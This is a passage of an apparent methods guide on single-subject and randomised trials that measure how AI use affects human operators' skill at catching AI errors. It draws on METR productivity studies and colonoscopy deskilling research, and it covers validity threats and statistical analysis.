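Mike Judge, a programmer with at least 25 years' experience, ran one of these trials alone. FlowingData's *Lack of promised coding productivity with AI tools* (2025) describes Judge as sceptical of the promised gains. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes Judge's account of the method. Before each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and then timed the work. After six weeks the two conditions were too close to tell apart, and Judge reckoned it would take another four months of data to show whether AI was helping or hindering.

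jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) sums up the result as "absolutely 0 noticeable impact", but the same page quotes Judge's figure of a median 21% slowdown with AI, which Judge says could be chance. The trial was inconclusive, which is different from showing that AI made no difference. It did count against very large gains, and Judge was confident that AI had not doubled the speed of the work.

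Four more months would have made the experiment nearly four times as long and roughly halved the standard error. Judge probably had difficulty because programming tasks vary so much. One may take ten minutes and the next a whole afternoon, whatever tools the programmer uses. Estimating each task before the toss helps, because the result can't influence the estimate. Eva's researcher has an easier job, since every day contains the same number of planted errors with the same mix of difficulty.

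METR used a similar method with 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. Across the 246 completed tasks, those with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

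The forecasts were useful even though the developers were wrong about AI's effect. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%. An oversight trial can similarly use pilot data to adjust for how hard each planted error is to catch.

The study shows why researchers should be careful about drawing conclusions about one person from a trial designed for a group. Three-quarters of the developers appeared to be slower with AI, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks on average. One participant reported on domenic.me doing nine tasks with AI and ten without. One task with AI took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of the expected 30 minutes, while one without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. With so few tasks, one overrun of that size can reverse an individual result.

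Several practical problems would also arise in an oversight trial. Becker and colleagues first tried assigning tasks in blocks but gave up because the developers' task lists were too short. Working days would be easier to assign in blocks because they don't run out. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments, so they could have saved the tasks from one condition for when they felt fresh. The researchers found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where they had forbidden it, at least once apparently by accident.

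### When people won't work without the AI

In the 2025 study, the developers accepted random assignment fairly well. Excluding 24 tasks that they dropped deliberately, mostly for reasons such as difficulty, they failed to finish seven tasks assigned to no AI and six assigned to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the follow-up was harder to run because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Ten of the 57 participants had also been in the first study.

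Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which fits this explanation.

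Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people include in the trial. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will correctly find no effect on the included tasks, but that result will be a badly wrong estimate for the developer's work as a whole.

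An oversight trial that takes AI away may understate the harm it is meant to measure, because the operators whose own skills have faded most may be the least willing to work without AI. They may refuse to take part, or hold back tasks they can no longer do alone. The researcher should therefore draw tasks from a complete list that the operator can't edit, count every task under its assigned condition, and report how many people declined and why. These steps won't make a reluctant person take part, so it's better to test an aid that leaves the AI in place whenever that would answer the question.

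METR is considering six other approaches, some better suited to studying oversight than others. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should persuade more people to comply. But a three-day experiment can't show what happens in week six unless the researcher repeats it, perhaps once in the first week of AI use and again two months later.

Giving participants fixed tasks prevents them from withholding the ones they would hate to do by hand. Planting errors in a batch chosen by the researcher already fixes the tasks. However, fixed tasks are less realistic, and a long trial needs many comparable errors.

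*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR's pilot of this approach, didn't require anyone to give up AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared groups, but an oversight researcher could alternate two models for one operator to test whether the newer one's errors are harder to catch. Such a trial wouldn't show how months of AI use had affected the operator, because it would have no condition without AI.

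METR's other proposals are less promising for this purpose. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing prevents comparison within one person, and METR expects it to worsen recruitment bias. Observing ordinary work doesn't require taking AI away, but the researcher can't tell which errors the operator missed. Questionnaires can mislead, as they did in 2025, when the developers felt faster but were slower. Tests of AI agents working alone show how often the agents fail, which helps researchers choose realistic errors to plant, but they leave out the operator.

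### Choosing among the three designs

The choice of design depends first on whether the effect fades, because a lasting effect rules out both reversal designs and N-of-1 trials. If the effect fades, the choice depends mainly on how quickly it starts and stops. A forced pause whose effect starts and stops immediately suits the daily switching of an N-of-1 trial, while an aid that takes several days to show its effect needs the longer phases of a reversal design. If the effect lasts and there is only one operator, one task and one tool, none of the three designs will work, and the researcher can only make an A-B comparison.

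| Design | Must the effect fade? | How fast must the condition switch? | How many operators? | Example of a suitable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Yes, within one phase | Every week or so, at least three times | One is enough | A written reason for each approval |
| Multiple baseline | No | Once in each tier | At least three, or one with three separate tasks or tools | A training course |
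| Randomised N-of-1 | Yes, before the next scored period | Every day or every few days, many times | One is enough | A forced pause |

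## False explanations that weeks of AI use invite

All three designs assume that, apart from the aid, nothing that affects the operator's score changes in step with the schedule. This is more likely to hold over one afternoon than over twelve weeks, when a vendor may replace the AI, the operator may pick up new habits, or a manager may double the workload. Researchers call such rival explanations threats to validity. They can make a useless aid look effective, hide a real effect, or look like a loss of control that never happened.

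### When the AI changes

METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 12-week study covers roughly three-quarters of a doubling, and by the end the best models would handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as at the start. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the 12 weeks would cover between 0.70 and 0.85 of a doubling. The horizons themselves are much less certain, but someone planning a study mainly needs the rate.

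The trend describes the best public models, mostly on software tasks. An operator's own tool may stay the same for two months and then change suddenly, and a longer time horizon doesn't show whether the remaining errors are easier or harder to see. They could well be harder. If an update removes the clumsy errors and leaves the subtle ones, an operator who is as careful as ever will catch a smaller share of the AI's real errors. Planted errors only partly avoid this problem, because a wrong figure may look less suspicious in a better-written report.

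An announced update is fairly easy to spot because the scores shift on a known date. To watch for unannounced updates, the researcher can give the AI the same test tasks every morning and count its errors. Comparing the wording of its answers won't work, because answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an Anthropic model rate the riskiness of 125 coding-agent actions, and its answers weren't exactly repeatable even with the randomness setting at zero. The overall error score was much steadier, staying between 0.372 and 0.378 in repeated runs, while a different Anthropic model scored 0.351 in its single run (lower is better). A fixed test set can therefore reveal at least some unannounced substitutions.

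| Response to updates | What the researcher gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The same AI in every phase | The vendor has to keep the old version available, and the employer may have moved on by the end |
| Log every change | A date to set against any jump in the scores | If the update and the aid arrive together, the log can't separate them |
| Restart the baseline | A clean comparison on the new version | It adds weeks, and frequent updates could prevent the study from ever finishing |

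Freezing is the best choice for testing a remedy. The freeze has to cover the AI's instructions, tools and approval settings as well as the model, since the employer's own staff may rewrite a prompt without thinking of it as an update. In an exposure study, freezing narrows the question to whether weeks with one version wear down control, which is not quite what happens to people at work. Logging takes little enough effort to do in every study. Restarting takes a lot of time. The 24-day reversal study runs for nearly five weeks, so monthly model updates would interrupt every attempt.

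### Learning the tool and losing the skill

Most people get better with a new tool for a while, whatever the researcher does. If the researcher introduces the aid in the second week, while the score is still rising, some of that improvement will look like an effect of the aid. Researchers usually address this with a practice period whose scores don't count.

Getting used to a tool can also make an operator worse at overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who adopts these shortcuts will work faster and may miss more errors.

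Some of the best evidence that AI use may erode an unaided skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system.

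Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Doctors need the same skill at finding adenomas to notice what the AI has missed, but the study did not measure control, because these examinations had no AI to correct.

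A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to establish because each centre introduced the AI once and nobody reversed the change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The second figure leaves out the 100 excluded procedures per centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether they had changed their habits instead.

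The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds existing trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients to the list. Patients were slightly younger in the second period, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what was recorded, and more than a third of the records didn't include the reason for the examination.

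Staggering the introduction of AI could have settled some of this. The four centres started on different dates, but only 19 days separated the first from the last, too small a gap to help when comparing three-month averages. We also can't learn much about any one doctor from the figures. Each doctor did an average of about 42 unaided examinations before the introduction and 34 after, so the change in a single doctor's rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is larger than the drop.

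*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a single-subject design. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (an A-B-A sequence). The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Across all thirteen, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two were unchanged. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of lasting loss or gain.

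The two results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit Osmani's idea about habits. However, the Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting the smallest ones. The less experienced doctors had also gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first phase and the last, enough to hide a modest loss. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection held up after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss there too.

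### Planted errors that stop being a surprise

After a month of sessions with 20 planted errors each, an operator has encountered about 400 of them and may have learned what kinds of errors the researcher tends to plant. Their score on planted errors can then rise while they keep missing the AI's own errors. In an A-B study, researchers can mistake this rise for an effect of the aid. In a trial that alternates conditions daily, it pushes scores in both conditions towards the maximum and shrinks the difference between them.

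Holding back some types of fault until the end can help show whether an operator has become better at finding faults in general or has learned to recognize familiar ones. Suppose an operator's hit rate climbs from 60% to 80% over six weeks, and in the last week the researcher introduces two types of fault the operator has never seen. If the operator catches 32 of 40 familiar faults but only 24 of 40 new ones, much of the gain probably came from recognition. The new types might also be harder, so the researcher should match the types for difficulty in the trial run and randomly choose which ones to hold back.

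The operator can also try to guess which of the faults they caught were planted. With ten planted faults and ten real ones, someone guessing blindly would get 15 or more right only about once in fifty attempts. If the operator does that well, the planted faults need to look more like the AI's own.

People who know they are being watched often try harder at first and relax as they forget about the observer, an effect known as reactivity. In an exposure study, this produces a high score in week 1 and a lower one in week 6, which is also what we would see if using the AI had eroded the operator's control. Some of the growing distraction among the Volvo drivers could have come from getting used to the cameras.

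If the operator agrees to their use, software logs from before the study can help show whether being studied changed the operator's behavior. If review time jumps by a third on the first day of the baseline and drifts back over the next two weeks, the operator was probably reacting to the study. The researcher should wait for this to settle before counting any scores. The researcher also has to give the operator equal attention in every phase. If an operator gets a friendly daily call about the new pause but no calls in the baseline, the researcher can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the calls.

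### When the work gets easier or heavier

The Norwegian colonoscopies show that the mix of patients can greatly affect a doctor's results. In the first two phases, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A doctor who happened to see more check-up patients in one phase would seem to have become much better at finding polyps.

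Even if every session has the same mix of planted errors, the surrounding work can change. Mitchell and colleagues note that an experienced programmer who moves to an unfamiliar language may start to rely too much on the AI. If so, they would miss planted errors that they used to catch. The researcher should record what kind of work each session contained and avoid scheduling a phase change in the week a new project starts.

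A fall in the number of real errors matters most when the researcher plants few errors. If the AI improves from five errors a day to one while the researcher plants 20 a day, the total drops from 25 to 21, which the operator may not notice. With only four planted errors a day, the total would drop from nine to five, and the operator might reasonably become slower to object.

Turan's paper offers a way to think about heavier loads, though Turan simulated the reviewers and did not observe any. In the model, the chance that a reviewer judges a request properly is

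*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to the 25th request, has a 50% chance of judging the 50th properly and only a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Under these assumptions, an operator with 40 requests a day would catch about 94% of the bad ones, provided they were spread evenly through the day. With 80 requests, the same operator would catch about 65%. An employer who doubled the load halfway through an exposure study could make the score fall steeply without any lasting change in the operator. Even a small change in settings can shift the load enough to do this. In Turan's data, raising the risk score at which the software asks for approval from 10 to 35 cut the share of safe actions it sent to the reviewer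 from 88% to 26%.

Turan's main result is that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the software sent all 125 actions for approval, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the 125. As Turan says, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it can't be evidence that they do. No one knows whether real operators tire at anything like the assumed rate. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command had a result in the same direction, but it compared different people.

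If fatigue is causing an operator to miss errors, the misses should cluster late in the session. The researcher can check this only if every session has the same number of outputs, with planted errors spread from beginning to end. Logging how much other work the operator did that day also helps, because someone may arrive at a short session already exhausted.

### Enrolling people after a bad week

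Suppose a company plants 20 errors a week in the work of each of 100 operators, all with a true hit rate of 60%. They will average 12 catches, but in a typical week about 13 of them will catch nine or fewer by chance. The company sends those 13 to a researcher who is testing a forced pause.

They caught an average of about 8.3 errors each in the bad week. The next week they will average about 12, because their low scores were due to chance. If the pause starts that week, regression to the mean will make it seem to have added 3.7 errors caught per person, slightly more than Eva gained in the invented trial above, even if the pause has no effect.

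Real operators differ, so some of the 13 would be weaker than average and would not recover fully. If their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 errors, the true variance is 2.25 and luck adds about 4.8, so only about a third of any gap from the average is likely to persist. Someone who caught eight errors would then be expected to catch about 10.7 the following week, a gain of 2.7 without any help.

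The same mistake can make AI use look harmful. Suppose the company lets people oversee its AI agent only if they catch at least 15 of the 20 errors in an entry test. If every candidate's true detection rate is 60%, those who pass will average about 15.6 on that test and about 12 when they repeat it six weeks later. A manager would think the operators had become worse at catching errors, although their true rate is still 60%.

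In either case the score moves back towards normal straight after selection, even if nothing else changes. A fresh baseline will show this if it excludes the score used to select the person. Better still, the researcher can enrol people by date or by lot.

### Unused aids and missing operators

An operator who clicks through a checklist without reading it will score about the same as without the checklist, and the researcher may conclude that checklists don't help. If a pause adds four catches a day when used properly, but the operator uses it properly on only half the days, the average gain will be two. Fidelity is how closely people follow the planned procedure.

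The colonoscopy studies differed in who controlled the AI. In Poland, software turned it on and off by date, without the doctors' input. The Norwegian doctors had to switch it on themselves and were advised to do so only while withdrawing the instrument, but two of them reported leaving it on for the whole examination. An oversight study should copy the Polish arrangement where it can, and log what the operator does with the aid as well as whether it was on.

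Excluding the days when the operator skipped the aid would make the aid look better than it is. People tend to skip things when they are busy, so the remaining days with the aid would be the quiet ones. The researcher should therefore count every day under its scheduled condition, and can report separately how often the operator used the aid.

Dropout distorts group results in much the same way. Each Norwegian doctor was supposed to do at least 100 examinations per phase, but three of the seven less experienced ones did only 17, 25 and 14 in the last phase. All three had started with below-average detection rates. The group's overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because doctors who found fewer polyps did a smaller share of the examinations, but the rise could be mistaken for learning. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the overall rate would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen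 and colleagues used a model that took account of who did each examination and found almost no change (odds ratio 1.03).

Plotting each operator separately prevents this error, but it can't replace the missing sessions. An operator who leaves because the work has become overwhelming may be the one whose control was failing. The researcher should report every operator who started, with the date and reason for leaving.

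### Before the first session and after an interruption

Most of these precautions are useless if the researcher thinks of them in week five. Before the first session, the researcher should:

- freeze the model, instructions, tools and approval settings if possible, and name someone to log any change;
- prepare a fixed set of test tasks for the AI to do each morning;
- enrol operators by date or by lot, and keep entry scores out of the baseline;
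- set the length of the practice period;
- hold back some types of planted error for the end;
- fix the number of outputs per session and spread the planted errors through it;
- decide how the software will record use of the aid;
- agree how to report missed days and dropouts;
- write down what to do if something changes midway.

The last item needs a rule based on what happened and when, never on whether the scores look promising. For a reversal design, a sensible rule is that all three changes of condition must happen under the same version of the AI, with at least three sessions in each phase. If the vendor updates the agent on day 22 of the 24-day study, the last phase already has three sessions, so the researcher can stop and analyse days 1 to 21. If the update comes on day 10, only one change of condition has happened, so the researcher should start a new baseline that day and run all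 four phases again, finishing on day 33 instead of day 24. The published record should still include the first nine days, marked as coming from the old version.

A multiple-baseline study can usually accommodate an update by delaying the next start date. Suppose the rule requires five sessions between the two. In the February schedule, an update on the morning of Tuesday 9 February would leave Ana only three sessions before her course on Thursday afternoon. Moving her course to the following Monday would give her five. Dan's and Ben's courses should also move two working days later to preserve the gaps.

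An N-of-1 trial needs the least adjustment after an AI update, because the update affects both days in a pair alike, whichever day the coin toss assigns to the aid. The researcher drops any pair that the update splits, continues the schedule, and reports the average difference between days with and without the aid, separately for the periods before and after the update. If the difference shrinks sharply, the aid may have helped only with the old version's errors.

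The same rule can cover a doubled workload or a long illness, with a new practice period if the operator has been away for more than about a week. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether an event is serious enough to apply the rule. The one exception is when real errors are getting through and could hurt other people. The researcher should then restore the aid immediately and deal with the design afterwards.

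## Analysing one operator's record

Even if all those precautions work, the researcher has to decide whether the operator's score really changed, and by how much. The usual first step is to plot the scores and look at them. In *Systematic Use of Visual Analysis for Assessing Outcomes in Single Case Design*, Ledford, Lane and Severini (2017) say that researchers should always do this, whatever statistics they calculate afterwards.

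### Reading the graph

A graph of the 24-day reversal study shows days on the horizontal axis and errors caught on the vertical axis. The vertical axis should run from 0 to 20, the lowest and highest possible scores. If it ran from 9 to 19, every change would look twice as large. Analysts then consider six features of the data.

| Feature | How to judge it | The code reviewer's record |
|---|---|---|
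| Level | Average score in each phase | 11.5, 16.2, 12.2, 16.8 |
| Trend | Slope of the best-fitting line within each phase | Never steeper than 0.15 errors a day |
| Variability | Spread of scores within each phase | Every score within 25% of its phase's median |
| Immediacy | Last three days of one phase against the first three of the next | +5.0, −3.3, +5.0 |
| Overlap | Scores that occur both with and without the aid | Only 14 |
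| Consistency | Similarity of phases under the same condition | Averages 0.7 apart in both conditions |

Analysts have to read level and trend together. If the reviewer had caught 12 errors on the first day with the aid and one more each day after that, the phase average would be 14.5, which would describe neither the beginning nor the end of the phase. Here the phases are flat, so the averages are fair summaries. The data are also stable. Ledford and colleagues generally call data stable when about 80% of the scores in a phase lie within 25% of the median, and all the scores in this record do.

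The last three features concern the changes between phases. Ledford and colleagues give more weight to consistency across those changes than to the size of any one, and by their standard the record demonstrates an effect.

### How often analysts disagree

Analysts would rarely disagree about a record this clear, but they often disagree about others. Ottenbacher, in *Interrater agreement of visual analysis in single-subject decisions*, pooled 14 studies with 789 raters and found an overall agreement of 0.58, which did not vary with the raters' experience. A later meta-analysis of 19 articles, *Interrater agreement between visual analysts of single-case data* (2015), found an overall agreement of 0.76.

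Some of that agreement is due to chance. Taylor and Lanovaz (2022), in *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods*, gave five analysts with doctorates 198 unlabelled A-B graphs from the treatment of six children with feeding problems. On average, two analysts agreed on 84% of the graphs. But if each saw a change in a third of the graphs, they would agree on 56% by chance. The average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

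Analysts can also agree and be wrong. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, simulated 1,024 A-B graphs, so they knew which ones contained a real effect. Five analysts with doctorates each judged between 63% and 74% of the graphs correctly. Answering "change" every time would have scored 62.5%, because 640 of the graphs contained an effect. One analyst saw a change in more than 40% of the graphs that had none. Adding a trend to the data made all five report more false effects.

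The test was hard because the baselines had only three or five points, some effects were no larger than the ordinary variation between days, and each graph showed a single change of condition. In the reversal record, by contrast, each gain is about two and a half times the standard deviation of the baseline, and there are three changes of condition to judge. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one person's visual judgement, especially the researcher's own. In *Visual scanpath training to emotional faces following severe traumatic brain injury*, the two raters reached 93% agreement, but they were judging their own experiment.

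A checklist can make the judgement more orderly. Ledford and colleagues provide one with yes-or-no questions about each feature, and other protocols turn such answers into a score. These tools help two analysts see where they disagree, though both could still be wrong.

The conservative dual-criterion method makes the analysis less dependent on judgement. Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010), in *Conservative Dual-Criterion Method for Single-Case Research*, explain how to use it with A-B, reversal and multiple-baseline graphs. The analyst extends the baseline's average and trend lines into the next phase, then moves both a quarter of a standard deviation in the expected direction. If enough of the new points lie beyond both lines, the analyst counts the change as real. In the reversal study, all six points lie beyond both lines after each of the three changes.

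In Lanovaz and Hranchuk's simulation, this method judged 73% of the graphs correctly, about as well as the best analysts did. A machine-learning classifier reached 81%, but they had trained it on 96,000 graphs from the same kind of simulation, an advantage it wouldn't have with real operators.

### How large the effect is

The simplest measure of the effect's size is the difference between the phase averages. Both times the researcher added the aid, the reviewer caught an average of 4.7 more errors a day.

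Nonoverlap of all pairs, used earlier to compare the two baselines, can also compare days with and without the aid. The first two phases give 36 pairs with one tie, so the result is 35.5/36, or 0.99. The last two phases give 1.00.

This measure reaches its maximum of 1.00 once the reviewer catches more errors on every day with the aid than on any day without it. It can't register improvement beyond that, so it is a poor way to compare two aids that both work well. In the second baseline, the reviewer never caught more than 14 errors in a day. The result would therefore be 1.00 whether they then caught exactly 15 errors every day with the aid or all 20, even though the average gain would be 2.8 errors in the first case and 7.8 in the second.

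A ratio of averages avoids that particular ceiling. The reviewer caught 1.41 times as many errors with the aid as without it in the first comparison, and 1.38 times as many in the second. However, the result depends on whether the researcher counts catches or misses:

| Comparison | Extra errors caught per day | Increase in errors caught | Reduction in errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline and first aid phase | 4.7 | 41% | 55% |
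| Second baseline and second aid phase | 4.7 | 38% | 60% |

The aid looks slightly better the first time if we count catches and the second time if we count misses. An employer will probably care more about misses, since those errors reach users.

With so many measures available, a researcher could calculate them all and report only the most favourable result. To prevent this, Manolov, Moeyaert and Fingerhut, in *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Designs*, ask researchers to choose and justify a measure before collecting any data. An overlap measure is the safe choice for a subjective rating, such as how thoroughly an operator thinks they checked, because the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 4 and 5. A ratio needs a scale with a true zero, such as a count of errors.

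### The randomization test

To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher can compare it with the results that every other permitted schedule would have given. This comparison is valid only if the schedule was chosen at random.

Eva's trial, with eight pairs of days, is the simplest case. Suppose the ten-second pause did nothing. Eva would then have caught 16 errors on the first Monday and 11 on the Tuesday whichever day had the pause, and the coin only decided whether the difference counted as +5 or −5. Eight tosses allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of plus and minus. The actual differences add up to 29, and only one other combination gives a total that large. It turns the fourth pair's −1 into +1, for a total of 31. The p-value, which is the probability of a total of at least 29 if the pause did nothing, is therefore 2/256, or about 0.008. It is one-sided because the researcher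 predicted an improvement. Counting equally large falls as well would double it to 0.016.

The researcher can also run the test in reverse to get a confidence interval. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* (Manolov and Onghena, 2023) mentions this option. The researcher assumes that the pause adds some fixed number of errors caught every day, subtracts that number from each of the eight differences, and repeats the test. At the 95% level, the data are compatible with any number from about 1.3 to 5.7. So the pause probably helped Eva, but possibly by much less than the average of 3.6.

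A reversal study needs a different random draw, because its days have to stay grouped in phases. Suppose that before day 1 the researcher drew the three change days at random, with at least three days in each phase, and got four phases of six days. The minimum lengths take up 12 of the 24 days. The other 12 can be divided among the four phases in any way, which gives C(15, 3) = 455 possible schedules.

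For each schedule, the researcher keeps the scores in their original order, moves the phase boundaries, adds the two B averages and subtracts the two A averages. The real schedule gives 9.33, the sum of the two 4.67 gains. The next highest result is 9.07, from a schedule in which the aid starts a day later. The p-value is therefore 1/455, or about 0.002. If the researcher had fixed each phase at six days, there would have been only one possible schedule and nothing to compare it with.

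When the number of days is fixed, longer phases leave fewer possible schedules, which raises the lowest possible p-value. The phase lengths needed for the What Works Clearinghouse's top rating would take up 21 of the 24 days, leaving only 20 possible schedules and a lowest possible p-value of exactly 0.05.

When a researcher draws lots for the order in which four operators take a course, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042. In the version of the February study where the course works, scores are 4.5 errors higher on average after the course than before it. No other order gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/24. In the version where the vendor's update causes the improvement, scores are still 3.0 errors higher after the course, but 12 of the 24 orders give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.5.

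Three operators can be ordered in only six ways. Manolov and Onghena point out that three operators can be enough if the researcher also draws each person's start date from two options that don't overlap with anyone else's, which raises the number of possible schedules to 48.

The p-value can be low even when not all three predictions come true. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* applies the 455-schedule test to a woman with a brain injury who received a new form of occupational therapy. Her average task score was 30% in the first baseline, 64% with the therapy, 54% after it stopped and 86% when it resumed. The p-value is again 1/455, assuming a random schedule, although her score never came close to its original level when the therapy stopped. The test measures how well the whole pattern fits the schedule, so the analyst still has to look at the graph to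 see which changes produced the fit.

### Choosing the day after seeing the scores

Ledford and colleagues repeat the usual advice to wait for steady scores before changing the condition. This is good practice for visual analysis, but it invalidates a randomization test, which treats every permitted schedule as equally likely. A researcher who waits for a low, steady baseline will tend to introduce the aid just after scores have fallen by chance. The chosen schedule will then show a larger improvement than most of the alternatives even if the aid does nothing, and the p-value will be too small.

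One solution is to wait for a stable baseline and then randomly choose the day to change conditions. If the reviewer's scores have settled by day 8, the researcher might draw the start date from days 9 to 13. There are then only five possible start dates, so a single change of condition can't give a p-value below 1/5.

Another option is to separate the person who watches the data from the person who knows the schedule. *Masked Visual Analysis* (Byun, Hitchcock and Ferron, 2017) describes a procedure in which the analyst who decides when to move on doesn't know who the participants are or who is receiving treatment. In a study of four reviewers, the analyst would see four anonymous graphs and say when the baselines were steady enough for the next person to start the course. A colleague would choose that person by lot. At the end, the analyst would try to name the order in which the four had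 taken the course. A random guess would be right one time in 24, so a correct answer gives a p-value of 1/24, and the baselines can be as long as they need to be.

### When neighbouring days resemble each other

If an operator has a cold, a low score on Monday makes a low score on Tuesday more likely. This tendency is called autocorrelation, and it means that each new day adds less information than it seems to. The lag-one correlation, *r*, measures how closely each day's score follows the previous day's. If the resemblance fades steadily as days get further apart, then *n* days tell us about as much about an average as

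*n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent days. With 24 days and a correlation of 0.3, that is 24 × 0.7/1.3, or about 13. An analyst who treated the 24 days as independent would underestimate the uncertainty, because the true standard error is about 1.36 times the one they would calculate. Lanovaz and Hranchuk cite a review in which the correlation in single-case graphs averaged 0.2, which would reduce 24 days to 16.

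One operator rarely supplies enough data to measure autocorrelation well. In the reversal study, high scores tend to be followed by lower ones within each phase, so there is no sign of positive autocorrelation, but six days per phase are too few to rule it out. The analyst should subtract each phase's average before checking, because otherwise the effect of the aid will make neighbouring days look alike.

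Autocorrelation harms some methods more than others. Manolov and colleagues note that the usual confidence intervals for nonoverlap of all pairs assume independent days. A randomization test doesn't, because it leaves the scores in their original order and relies only on the random schedule. But it may need more data to detect an effect. Manolov and Tanious (2023), in *Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures*, simulated studies in which a person has to meet a target that changes in steps. About 28 to 30 measurements could give enough power when the data were independent, but positive autocorrelation raised the number needed.

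Autocorrelation can even help when switching is frequent. If a cold lowers Eva's score on both Monday and Tuesday, most of its effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one day's score from the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores, the variance of their difference is 30% lower than if they were independent.

### Effects that build up slowly

The comparisons described so far work best when the score jumps soon after the condition changes and then stays at its new level. A forced pause may produce that pattern, but an operator who loses control through months of AI use will probably lose it gradually.

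Suppose an operator takes a weekly test on archived AI output for 16 weeks. Their employer gives them an AI system in week 7, chosen at random from weeks 5 to 12. They catch 14 errors on each test before the system arrives, then half an error fewer each week, ending at 9. For simplicity, the example has no random variation.

The average falls by 2.75 errors after week 7. If we instead treat week 12 as the week the AI was introduced, the fall is 3.3, because the later weeks are the worst. Six of the eight possible start weeks give a fall at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.75, even though the decline began exactly when the AI was introduced and continued without a pause.

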